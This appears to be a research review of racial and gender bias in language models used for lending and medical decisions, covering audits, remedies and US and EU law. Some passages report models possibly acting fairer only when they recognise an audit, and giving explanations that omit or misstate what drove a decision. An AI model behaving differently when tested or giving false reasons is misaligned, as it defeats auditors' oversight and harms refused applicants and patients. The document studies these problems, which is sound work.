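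Bias tests don't agree on which models are worse. In Guey and colleagues' study, eight of ten tests detected gender bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no more than random rankings would (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers added six older or smaller models, only two of the six tests they could compare found more bias in that group than in the leading models. Most of the tests had few questions, so the study could have missed weak agreement. Still, a bank that chose its model from one published ranking would have little reason to expect the same order on its own loan files.

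### Weighting bias by the harm it could do

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, combine results from different tasks according to how much harm a biased answer could do:

| Severity | Weight | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3 | Medical decisions, legal judgment, recruitment, mental health |
| Moderate | 2 | Education, recommendations, translation |
| Mild | 1 | News summaries, general chatbots |

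The benchmark doesn't include lending, but it treats a lost job as severe and would presumably treat a refused mortgage the same way. The researchers calculated each model's overall score as a weighted average of its fairness scores on 12 data sets. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first of eight models, with 60.7 out of 100.

Mekky and colleagues report that the weights change the ranking substantially, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place to fourth. But their unweighted totals do not match the plain averages of the 12 scores they list. GPT-4.1 ranks fifth by both the plain average and the published weighted scores. The clearest change is in the order of o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, with o4-mini overtaking GPT-4.1-mini, which had been about one point ahead.

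The separate medical scores would be more useful to a hospital. On clinical questions that varied the patient's gender and ethnicity, GPT-4.1 scored 0.36 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.81. The other medical data set tests whether misleading hints sway a model, not bias against a group. The mental health scores should also be read with caution, because one small Llama model refused more than 6,200 prompts on one data set and the benchmark counted its empty answers as unfair.

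The benchmark gives little evidence that larger models are fairer when the stakes are high. On severe harms, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 45.7, 46.8 and 45.5. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before answering, did better than the average of three standard commercial models on severe harms (64.3 against 53.9) but worse on moderate ones (48.3 against 61.0).

### Real progress or better test recognition?

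If a newer model shows a smaller gap, it may discriminate less, or it may be better at detecting that it is being tested. The evidence can only partly separate these explanations because the newest models also tend to be best at recognising tests.

The evidence for real progress is strongest for names in hiring. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested showed no clear penalty for Black names in disguised rankings or single applications, even though they almost never described the rankings as fairness tests in their own words and never did so for the applications. When the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, the small rating advantage for Black names shrank from 0.075 to 0.009, while the share of requests the models identified as fairness tests stayed at 62% to 64%. This suggests that the smaller gap did not come from better recognition, but the result covers only two models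 and one task, and a model may recognise a test without saying so.

We can't rule out either explanation for loans and triage, because the rankings were too imprecise and no one has run a comparable disguised test with dialect or neighbourhood as the cue. Lukk's results also fit both explanations, and a more charitable one, that dividing money equally between identical appeals is the right answer.

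A more direct test would keep the loan file the same and change only whether the model recognises the audit. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed models' behaviour in safety tests. If suppressing those signals during a loan audit made a racial gap appear, the earlier result showing little or no gap would have depended on the model recognising the audit. If the gap stayed near zero, the result would be much better evidence that the model treats applicants alike.

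## What reduces the disparities

A lender or hospital that finds a gap between groups can remove the cue from the file, tell the model to ignore it, alter the model, or change what staff and other software do with the answer. Each approach has narrowed a gap in at least one experiment, but several did much worse in another, usually one with a subtler cue or a more realistic file. All the decisions in these experiments were simulated.

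### Removing the cue

Leaving out a person's race considerably reduces disparities, even if other cues remain. Most of GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared when Bowen and colleagues replaced the race label with a name. A lender could also hide the name, since the model can assess the loan without it.

Some cues don't need to be in the file. Every prompt in the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues stated the district's minority percentage, even those that told the model to disregard it. Without that figure, the two versions of each file would have been nearly identical, so most of the gap would have disappeared. But a real loan file also contains an address, which may reveal much the same information.

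Signs of a patient's race are harder to remove from hospital notes. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied discharge summaries of Black and white patients, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. They used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to race in two small Gemma-2 models from Google. One feature scored a random Black patient higher than a random white patient 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this may come from the few notes that stated race, if most of them were about Black patients. But the feature also responded to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison. Doctors need to know about drug use and old gunshot wounds, so a hospital can't delete these details to hide a patient's race.

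In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a similar problem in hiring. They added one line to anonymised résumés, naming an alumni group at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. The models favoured the candidates linked to the Black colleges.

Removing a cue can also do harm when the trait is clinically relevant. *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) contrasts pregnancy complications, where a patient's sex matters, with pain treatment, where race should not. For similar reasons, Ahsan and Wallace tried only to stop race from affecting tasks to which it was irrelevant, not to remove it from the model altogether. A hospital could likewise decide for each task which traits to show a model, for example by hiding the patient's sex when the model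 rates the pain of a broken arm and including it when the model suggests causes of abdominal pain.

### Telling the model to be fair

Bowen and colleagues repeated their 6,000 requests to GPT-4 Turbo, adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before asking about approval and again before asking about the interest rate. The approval gap disappeared for applicants with weak and strong credit alike, and the gap in interest rates fell from 35 basis points to 14. The extra penalty for Black applicants with weaker credit also shrank, from 11.4 basis points per standard deviation of credit score to 3.5. The instruction lowered white applicants' rates as well, by about 11 basis points on average, so a lender would have to check that the new rates still covered its risk.

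A second instruction, to comply with the fair-lending laws, was less effective. It removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap. The researchers tested both instructions only on GPT-4 Turbo, and only in files that stated the applicant's race.

Agarwal and colleagues had much less success with the three instructions they tried on four small models. The first was to make fair decisions that complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The second was to consider only the applicant's finances and not let the neighbourhood's demographics affect the decision or the reasons. In the third, they told the model that it was a fair-lending examiner and that any such effect would be illegal. The table shows the average gap in refusals between the minority and white versions of a file, in percentage points.

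| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

No instruction helped all four models. The general request for fairness raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points, the largest increase in the audit.

The instructions also made the reasons for refusal worse. Without them, the models cited "Other" significantly more often for the minority version in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. That number rose to 35 with the general request for fairness and 29 with the examiner's role. For Black districts in Illinois, the general request led Qwen to cite "Other" in 68.1% of refusals for the minority version and 41.7% for the white version, and to give fewer specific reasons for the minority version. The instruction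 to ignore the neighbourhood halved Llama-3.1's gap in refusals, but the model then cited credit history, which the files lacked, more often for the minority version in 10 of 15 combinations. It had shown no such difference without the instruction.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflicting results. An instruction against bias clearly applies to a line such as "Race: Black" in a file, but a model might treat a neighbourhood's demographics as a legitimate fact about the house. That can't be the whole explanation, because the second instruction named the minority percentage and still made a large difference only to Llama-3.1. GPT-4 Turbo is also far larger than the other models and probably better at following instructions. It was given a credit score, while the small models had less information about each applicant. Bowen and colleagues put their instruction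 right before each question. Agarwal and colleagues put theirs in an opening message, in a chat format that most of the models had not learned, which may have weakened it. They suggest repeating the audit with each model's own format and with simulated credit scores, which would show how much those two differences matter.

An anti-bias instruction that works in a short prompt may also fail in a longer one. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions in hiring, and all the models treated Black and white candidates almost equally when the prompt was simple. When they added realistic details about the employer, the gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Asking three commercial models to reason before answering removed a similar gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to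 accept only the top 10% of candidates. A bank's real prompt is likely to contain many such details, so the bank should test the instruction in that prompt.

In medicine, Ahsan and Wallace told Gemma-2 not to make assumptions based on the patient's race. This reduced the racial difference in four of five tasks. In the fifth, which was to judge whether a patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected and made the model lean towards "yes" for white patients.

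Earlier results look more encouraging than they should. Of the 24 studies Omar and colleagues reviewed, seven tested a remedy, and six of those reported smaller disparities. Four of the seven used prompts. The other three used debiasing algorithms on older models, for tasks far removed from treating patients, such as predicting emotions or processing legal text.

### Editing the model's internal signals

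Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the model's hidden states. They first ran each model on short invented cases and took the average difference between its hidden states for Black and white people, much as Tripathy and Buckmann later did with mortgage files. This difference gives a direction, *u*, along which the states vary with race. While the model reads a résumé, the software moves each hidden state to the midpoint between the groups:

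new state = h − (position of h along u − midpoint) × u

Suppose the average position is 2 for one group and 6 for the other. The midpoint is 4, so the researchers would move every state to 4 on this direction and leave it otherwise unchanged. They did the same for gender, in every layer and at every word.

After the researchers edited four open-weight models, the remaining gaps under the realistic prompts were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when a college was the only cue to race, although the researchers had derived the direction from names. This suggests that the models had preferred candidates from Black colleges at least partly because of race, and not just because of the colleges' prestige.

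The edit lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2-27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3-27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3-12B. A cruder edit that set the position to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

A lender could use this method only with a model whose internals it can change, which rules out most commercial models. The test covered two races, two genders and one kind of decision. The gaps it removed favoured Black and female candidates. The method should work equally well on gaps that disadvantage them, but the experiment did not show that. Karvonen and Marks also cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who removed about half of the racial bias from two small models but found that the edit worked poorly on differently worded prompts.

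Ahsan and Wallace's results in medicine are a reason for caution. They switched off the feature linked to Black patients in Gemma-2 and had the model invent cases of particular conditions. The share of Black patients in cocaine abuse cases fell from 88% to 46%, compared with 64% when they only told the model to avoid stereotypes. But when the model had to judge real hospital summaries or pain cases, switching off all the race features they could find made no difference in three of five tasks and only a slight difference in the other two.

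Their explanation is that race may be easy to isolate in a simple task but entangled with clinical concepts in a real note. If the model represents a disease partly by who gets it, removing race may damage its representation of the disease. The method could also explain the result, since they switched off a few features in one layer, or at most five layers, while Karvonen and Marks shifted the states in every layer. Nobody appears to have tried the stronger edit on a loan file or a hospital note.

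### Retraining and correcting clinical models

Poulain and colleagues retrained four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. They began with about 1,500 clinical questions that did not mention the patient's race or gender. A stronger "teacher" model, Google's Gemini, answered each one. The researchers then added a random race and gender to each question and had the model in training answer it twice. A program picked the answer closer in meaning to the teacher's, and training made the model more likely to give answers like it. The model thus learned to answer a question about a Black woman, for example, as the teacher had answered the same question without her race or gender.

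Before retraining, OpenBioLLM, one of the medical models, was especially sensitive to the patient's group. In 6 of 10 cases, its probability of recommending an advanced scan differed by more than 15 percentage points between at least two groups, and in one case by 35. After retraining, the gaps in pain treatment, scans and referrals narrowed for all four models. In a triage task, the remaining differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. The models' accuracy on 500 questions about medical research did not fall much.

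The method rewards an answer for resembling the teacher's, which doesn't guarantee that it is fair or even correct. If the teacher recommends too little pain treatment for everyone, the retrained model will learn to do the same. The method worked only slightly less well when each model acted as its own teacher. The accuracy test is a weak safeguard, since answering questions about research papers is different from treating patients. All four models are now old.

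*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) presents a newer method that corrects individual answers without retraining. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B whether hospital notes showed each of 16 diseases, describing the patient once as male and once as female. The answer changed in 25.1% of cases overall and in 53.5% for high blood pressure, although the notes usually contain plenty of evidence about it, such as readings and prescriptions. The researchers changed the gender only in the prompt, so some notes presumably still contained pronouns that contradicted it, which may have caused some of the changes.

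The method tracks how strongly the model leans towards "yes" or "no" from layer to layer. If an early layer and the last one lean the same way and the preference has grown, the software strengthens that preference. If the model leans towards "yes" but the preference has not grown enough, the software pushes the answer towards "no". Otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged. The procedure does not refer to gender, so a hospital could use it without knowing which cue was skewing the model's answers.

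The correction reduced the share of answers that changed with the patient's gender from 25.1% to 21.5%. It helped most with high blood pressure (from 53.5% to 38.0%) and diabetes (from 35.1% to 21.5%), but the share rose for two of the 16 diseases. The researchers did not report whether answers were wrong more often for men or for women, so it is unclear which group would benefit from the correction.

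The study's most useful lesson may be that a remedy can introduce errors as well as fix them. The correction fixed 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. An instruction to rely only on clinical findings fixed 12.9% of errors and made 2.8% of correct answers wrong. Because the model had been right more than six times as often as it had been wrong, the instruction introduced 126 more errors than it fixed. Asking the model to reason step by step fixed 35.7% of errors but made almost half of the correct answers wrong. A hospital that tracked only the gap between men and women could adopt a remedy that made care worse for both.

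### Changing the process around the model

A lender can also limit the model to extracting facts from documents, as in the hybrid systems mentioned earlier. A fixed formula that doesn't use the applicant's name then calculates the score. Staff can inspect the formula and check most of the extracted facts against the documents.

The extraction can still be biased. *MortarBench* (2026) had agents read mortgage files and identify deposits that could be of foreign origin. The models labelled deposits as foreign more often when the attached name was not English, by an average of 58.3 percentage points. Giving the agent a more structured procedure cut this gap to 33.1 points. The task encouraged the models to guess from names, so a lender that asked only for amounts and dates would probably get less biased answers. But if "possible foreign deposit" became a field on the form, the formula would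 treat the model's guess as a fact. There appears to be no published test of whether splitting the work in this way reduces unequal loan decisions overall.

Whatever the design, the lender needs to know that its audit can detect bias. Morla and colleagues checked theirs by adding a large, known disparity to the scores and confirming that the analysis found it. A lender could do the same with disparities of several sizes to find the smallest one its audit can detect. It could also add matched test files to the ordinary queue, so that they pass through the real instructions, cut-offs and reviewers. A model would also be less likely to recognise them as a test there. The lender needs to repeat the audit when the instructions change, because Tripathy and Buckmann found wording that brought back a gap in a model that had seemed fair. They recommend testing the model's internals as well as its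 answers.

An audit should compare reasons as well as decisions. A lender that monitored only approvals would have missed the vaguer reasons Mistral-7B gave for refusing applicants from minority districts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about medicine, where a model may give the right diagnosis and then add an assumption about the patient's lifestyle or willingness to take medication.

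Reading a model's reasons one at a time is not enough to detect bias, because they rarely disclose that a person's group influenced the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either attribute. When Ahsan and Wallace artificially strengthened the internal feature for Black patients in two Gemma-2 models, the share of patients judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 and 80 percentage points, but none of the explanations mentioned race. Agarwal and colleagues compared thousands of matched pairs and found biased reasons that no single refusal letter would have revealed.

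Monitoring real decisions by group covers what simulations leave out, including the reviewers and the actual applicants, but it is slow. Bowen and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 960 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.7-point difference in approval rates. Detecting a difference half that size takes roughly four times as many, and a small lender might wait years to see that many applicants from a minority group. Real groups also differ in income and debts, so a gap in approvals does not show that the model caused it. A lender therefore also needs matched test files.

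### Using data on race to test but not to decide

A lender can't monitor approvals by race unless it knows applicants' race. According to Bowen and colleagues, US mortgage lenders usually collect this information for later analysis but may not use it in the decision. In practice, that means storing it where the model and the loan officers can't access it, and having a separate team match it to the decisions afterwards.

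Deleting data on race would remove one cue but leave proxies such as neighbourhood in place. Suppose a lender approves 900 of 1,000 white applicants and 150 of 200 Black applicants, partly because its model reacts to their neighbourhoods. Without data on race, the lender can see that it approved 87.5% of applicants overall, but not that it approved 90% of white applicants and 75% of Black applicants. It also can't tell whether a new prompt has narrowed the gap.

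If a lender keeps race data and finds a racial gap, the simplest repair would be to add points to Black applicants' scores, but that would be deciding by race. The lender can instead make a change that applies to everyone, such as removing the neighbourhood figures, rewriting the instructions or choosing another model, and then use the race data to check the result. These repairs are less precise and may leave some of the gap.

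Auditors can use matched test files without knowing any customer's race, because they invent the race of each test applicant. These tests are poor at detecting disparate impact, so they can't replace monitoring. Editing a model's internal signal for race also doesn't require customers' race on file. But this method finds the trace of race in each application and moves it to a neutral value, and it is unclear whether a regulator would regard that as ignoring race or using it.

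## Legal protection for refused applicants and patients

US law forbids racial discrimination in mortgage lending and sex discrimination in emergency care, including when the decision follows a language model's recommendation. A Black applicant refused a mortgage because of a biased model therefore has a legal claim in principle, as does a woman with chest pain who is kept waiting because a model rated her less urgent than it would have rated a man. The applicant will get a letter giving reasons for the refusal, but the patient may never learn that a model rated her.

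### What the refusal letter must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age, religion and several other traits, and the CFPB's Regulation B sets out detailed rules for applying it. A lender normally must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the main reasons or explain how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must describe what the lender actually considered, so a letter that mentions only "internal standards" or a low score breaks the rule.

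The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) stressed in comments to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that lenders have the same duty to give specific reasons for a refusal whether they use an algorithm or a more conventional method. Specific reasons are especially important with complex algorithms, because applicants may not expect data from outside their application to count against them.

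A lender that gives "Other" as its reason for a refusal must say what the reason was. The line on Regulation B's sample letter reads "Other, specify". The models in the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues returned only code numbers, so a lender using them would have had to find out what "Other" meant. It could ask the model, but the model would write a new explanation after the decision, and that explanation might be unrelated to the cause of the refusal.

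A false reason can be worse than a vague one. One model in that audit cited the credit history of applicants whose files contained none. An applicant who believed it could spend months repairing a credit record that had played no part in the refusal. If the district's minority percentage had influenced the model's decision, the lender would have to admit that in an accurate letter, which it is unlikely to do.

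A refused loan applicant can check some of the lender's reasons. If the lender cites collateral, Regulation B entitles the applicant to a free copy of the appraisal. If the lender relied on a credit report, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors. But federal law doesn't require the lender to say in the denial letter that a language model was involved.

### Regulation B without disparate impact

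Until July 2026, Regulation B also covered disparate impact. A practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. A borrower could therefore have challenged a model's use of neighbourhood figures without proving that anyone meant to exclude Black applicants.

In November 2025, the CFPB proposed to end disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed on 22 April 2026. Under the new text, quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the Act does not provide for an "effects test", another name for disparate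 impact. A neutral criterion can still be illegal as a proxy, but only if somebody designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait.

A language model's bias may well fall outside that exception. The model can learn from its training text to use neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, without anyone at the lender or the developer choosing this. If a lender discovered the problem and kept using the model, a court might take that as evidence of intent.

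The borrower has a better case if the model reacted to a stated race. That looks like disparate treatment, which Regulation B's official commentary has long treated as illegal even without a conscious intent to discriminate. It is unsettled how courts would apply this to a lender that didn't know what its software was doing. A model that reacts to a surname leaves no email showing intentional bias, but according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, lenders will now face claims only where emails or other documents show such bias.

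The new rule is in force, but courts may overturn it. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and Husch Blackwell notes that no federal appeals court has definitively ruled out disparate-impact claims under the Act.

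### The argument over disparate impact

The legal dispute is mostly about the wording of the statutes. When the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on the Act's ban on acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase about effects. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase and forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, which the CFPB interprets as referring to the lender's intent. In *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau therefore presents its rule change as bringing lenders' duties into line with the statute.

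NCLC replies that Congress modelled the Act on *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 decision that recognised disparate impact in employment, and that committee reports from the time confirm this. Congress then amended the Act several times over 50 years without removing the effects test from Regulation B. This history is good evidence that Congress expected the Act to cover disparate impact. But a federal appeals court in Washington has pointed out that the employment statute in *Griggs* contained a phrase about effects that the Act lacks, so the wording favours the CFPB. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the bureau.

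Whether such liability is good policy is disputed. The US housing department, HUD, argues in its official summary, reposted by Compliance Alliance as *Proposed Rule* (2026), that its own rules presumed unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes differed between groups. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It stated that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes", according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). There is a real danger that a lender afraid of lawsuits will quietly set easier standards for some races, which would be disparate treatment, or give up an accurate measure of risk because groups differ on it.

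HUD's description seems exaggerated. Under the business-need defence, a lender could use the ratio of debt to income even if that excluded more Black applicants, provided no equally good alternative excluded fewer. The 2015 ruling also requires a plaintiff to identify the specific policy that caused the gap, according to Bank Director's *AI Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance*, so a difference in approval rates is not enough on its own.

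The argument for liability is stronger with language models than with human loan officers, because a model can discriminate without anyone intending it. The remedy may also be simple, such as deleting one figure from the prompt. A law that punishes only intentional discrimination discourages lenders from looking for bias, since a lender that finds a gap between groups and keeps the model looks worse than one that never checked. The CFPB has tried to reduce this disincentive by indicating that lenders may still monitor results by group.

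### Mortgages, other loans and the states

The Fair Housing Act still protects refused mortgage applicants. It covers loans to buy, improve or borrow against a home. In January 2026, HUD proposed removing its disparate-impact rules and leaving the matter to the courts. HUD does not appear to have completed the repeal, which in any case could not undo the Supreme Court's interpretation of the statute.

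A borrower who is refused a loan can expect little federal help. HUD decided in September 2025 to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Banking Dive reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has stopped examining them for disparate impact, though it still looks for disparate treatment. The borrower would probably need a private lawyer, an advocacy group or a state official willing to take the case.

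Someone refused a car loan or credit card can't normally use the Fair Housing Act, so state law matters more. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that they would keep enforcing civil-rights protections in lending and healthcare, according to Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

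In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI underwriting models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which she said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. She also alleged that Earnest had sent refusal letters with inaccurate reasons. Because of the settlement, no court tested the claims, and the case did not concern a language model. But the college default rate worked much like a neighbourhood figure, and the state could object to it without proving that Earnest had meant to exclude anyone.

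### What regulators and mortgage buyers ask of lenders

Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. Agarwal and colleagues point out that practical methods for auditing such systems for bias remain limited. The requirements are conditions for doing business with the two companies, so they don't give refused applicants a right to sue, although the lenders' documents could become evidence in a lawsuit. The companies' regulator has repealed its fair-lending regulation, effective 9 March 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Fair Lending, Fair Housing, and Equitable Housing Finance Plans* (2026).

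On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its bank examiners, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled after the administration's new term for AI in general. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions and has six parts: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners are to look more closely at systems whose mistakes would do more damage or that act with less human supervision. The framework creates no enforceable standards. A bank "may" document a system's purpose and "may" arrange human review.

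Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the OCC's AI framework for banks does not address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) quotes Better Markets' AI director, Evan LeFlore, who asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal can call its processes credible. His colleague Phillip Basil added that the framework leaves out the ultimate responsibility of boards and senior managers, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC does not appear to have replied publicly.

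The complaint about inconsistency seems fair. According to Morrison Foerster, examiners should not require banks to set a separate limit on the AI risk they accept, yet the framework suggests that boards may set one. The complaint about explanations is only partly fair. The OCC acknowledges that AI may make outcomes harder to explain but doesn't change a bank's legal duties, so the bank must still give every refused applicant specific reasons. However, the framework has no requirement to test whether those reasons are true.

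### What the patient can find out and contest

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment normally gets written reasons and can appeal, often to an outside reviewer. A patient rated by a model in the emergency department has no equivalent way to challenge the rating, because nobody has formally refused her anything. Federal privacy law entitles her to see records that the hospital uses to make decisions about her. These should include the model's rating, but only if the hospital saved it.

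Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all US hospitals. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both a kidney formula on paper and a language model. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these traits as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

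The duty to look for tools with inputs that measure traits such as race is easier to apply to a formula with a box for race than to a language model that infers race from a doctor's notes. A hospital could argue that its model has no such input, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply. Section 1557 also does not protect people for being homeless or poor, so the rule leaves out many of the patients whom models treated most differently in the audits. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, which weakened the position of transgender patients. The rule usually does not cover consumer chatbots, because no hospital is using them.

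The requirements for decision support tools were still in force at the end of 2025 but may have changed since. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its own rules for organisations that receive federal money. The health department does not appear to have publicly penalised any hospital over a language model.

A patient can complain to the Department of Health and Human Services, normally within 180 days, or sue. Many courts require proof of intentional discrimination in private race-discrimination suits under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, because the Supreme Court limited suits under the underlying civil-rights law in 2001. A malpractice claim may be easier. A woman who sues for malpractice has to show that her care fell below the accepted standard and injured her, but not that her sex affected it. The claim will fail if treating her immediately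 and asking her to wait were both reasonable, even if the model always recommended waiting for women.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers and users before anyone complains. It treats several uses of AI in credit and medicine as high-risk. The duties for these uses were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them.

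| High-risk use | Duties now begin |
|---|---|
| Judging a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding eligibility for public healthcare services, by or for a public authority | 2 December 2027 |
| Sorting emergency calls and triaging emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need assessment by an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

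The credit category excludes systems used to detect fraud. A system that performs only a narrow procedural task may also be exempt, unless it profiles people. A bank that uses a language model only to copy an income figure from a payslip might therefore avoid the duties, but a bank that uses one to judge how reliable the applicant seems would not.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias and build in human oversight and automatic logging. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in some important decisions, but this right depends on the high-risk categories, so it probably will not apply until the rules for high-risk systems do.

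Mortgage lenders in the EU must already tell applicants if a refusal was based on automated processing, which US lenders need not do. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. Applicants then have the right under data-protection law to contest the result and have a person review it. A newer consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right to an explanation and a review when a lender assesses someone automatically, but it does not cover mortgages. Under-treated patients gain less from these laws because a doctor normally makes the final decision and the patient may not know that there is anything to contest.

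### Proving what the model did

Evidence that a model is biased does not show that it harmed a particular person. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the figures for Hispanic districts in New York with those of a white district, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate for files from the Hispanic districts fell from 54.7% to 34.0%. The original district figures therefore account for about 38% of the refusals, or somewhat more if the white district's figures caused a few new ones. A US civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. A refused applicant relying on these figures alone would probably not meet that standard, even though they show the largest gap in the study.

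Rerunning the applicant's file would be far better evidence. If the model always gives its most likely answer, and it approves the file after an investigator changes only the neighbourhood figures, those figures caused its recommendation. The test requires the exact file and instructions, and the same model version and settings. If answers vary from run to run, as DeepSeek's did in the triage audit, one rerun proves little, and an investigator would have to run each version of the patient's case many times.

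Regulation B requires lenders to keep an application, and any recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months. This should include a language model's saved recommendation, but it is less clear that it includes the instructions given to the model. An applicant has up to five years to sue, so before the case begins the lender may lawfully have discarded the file and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. The EU's postponed rules will generally require users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, which may also be too short for someone who learns of the problem late.

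A complete record of the model's answer does not show whether it changed the human reviewer's decision. The loan officer might have refused the application anyway, and the nurse might have chosen the same urgency level without seeing the model's recommendation. To find out, the lender or hospital would have to record the reviewer's own judgment before showing them the recommendation, which would take time and remove some of the benefit of using a model.

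A borrower claiming disparate impact needs figures on many applicants rather than a reconstruction of one decision. HMDA data provide some of these figures for mortgages, but the public version doesn't show whether a lender used a language model. The lender's own matched tests may provide better evidence. To encourage testing, Regulation B lets lenders keep the results confidential if they correct the problems they find. A lender could therefore discover bias, fix the model for later applicants and never have to show the results to a borrower it had already refused.
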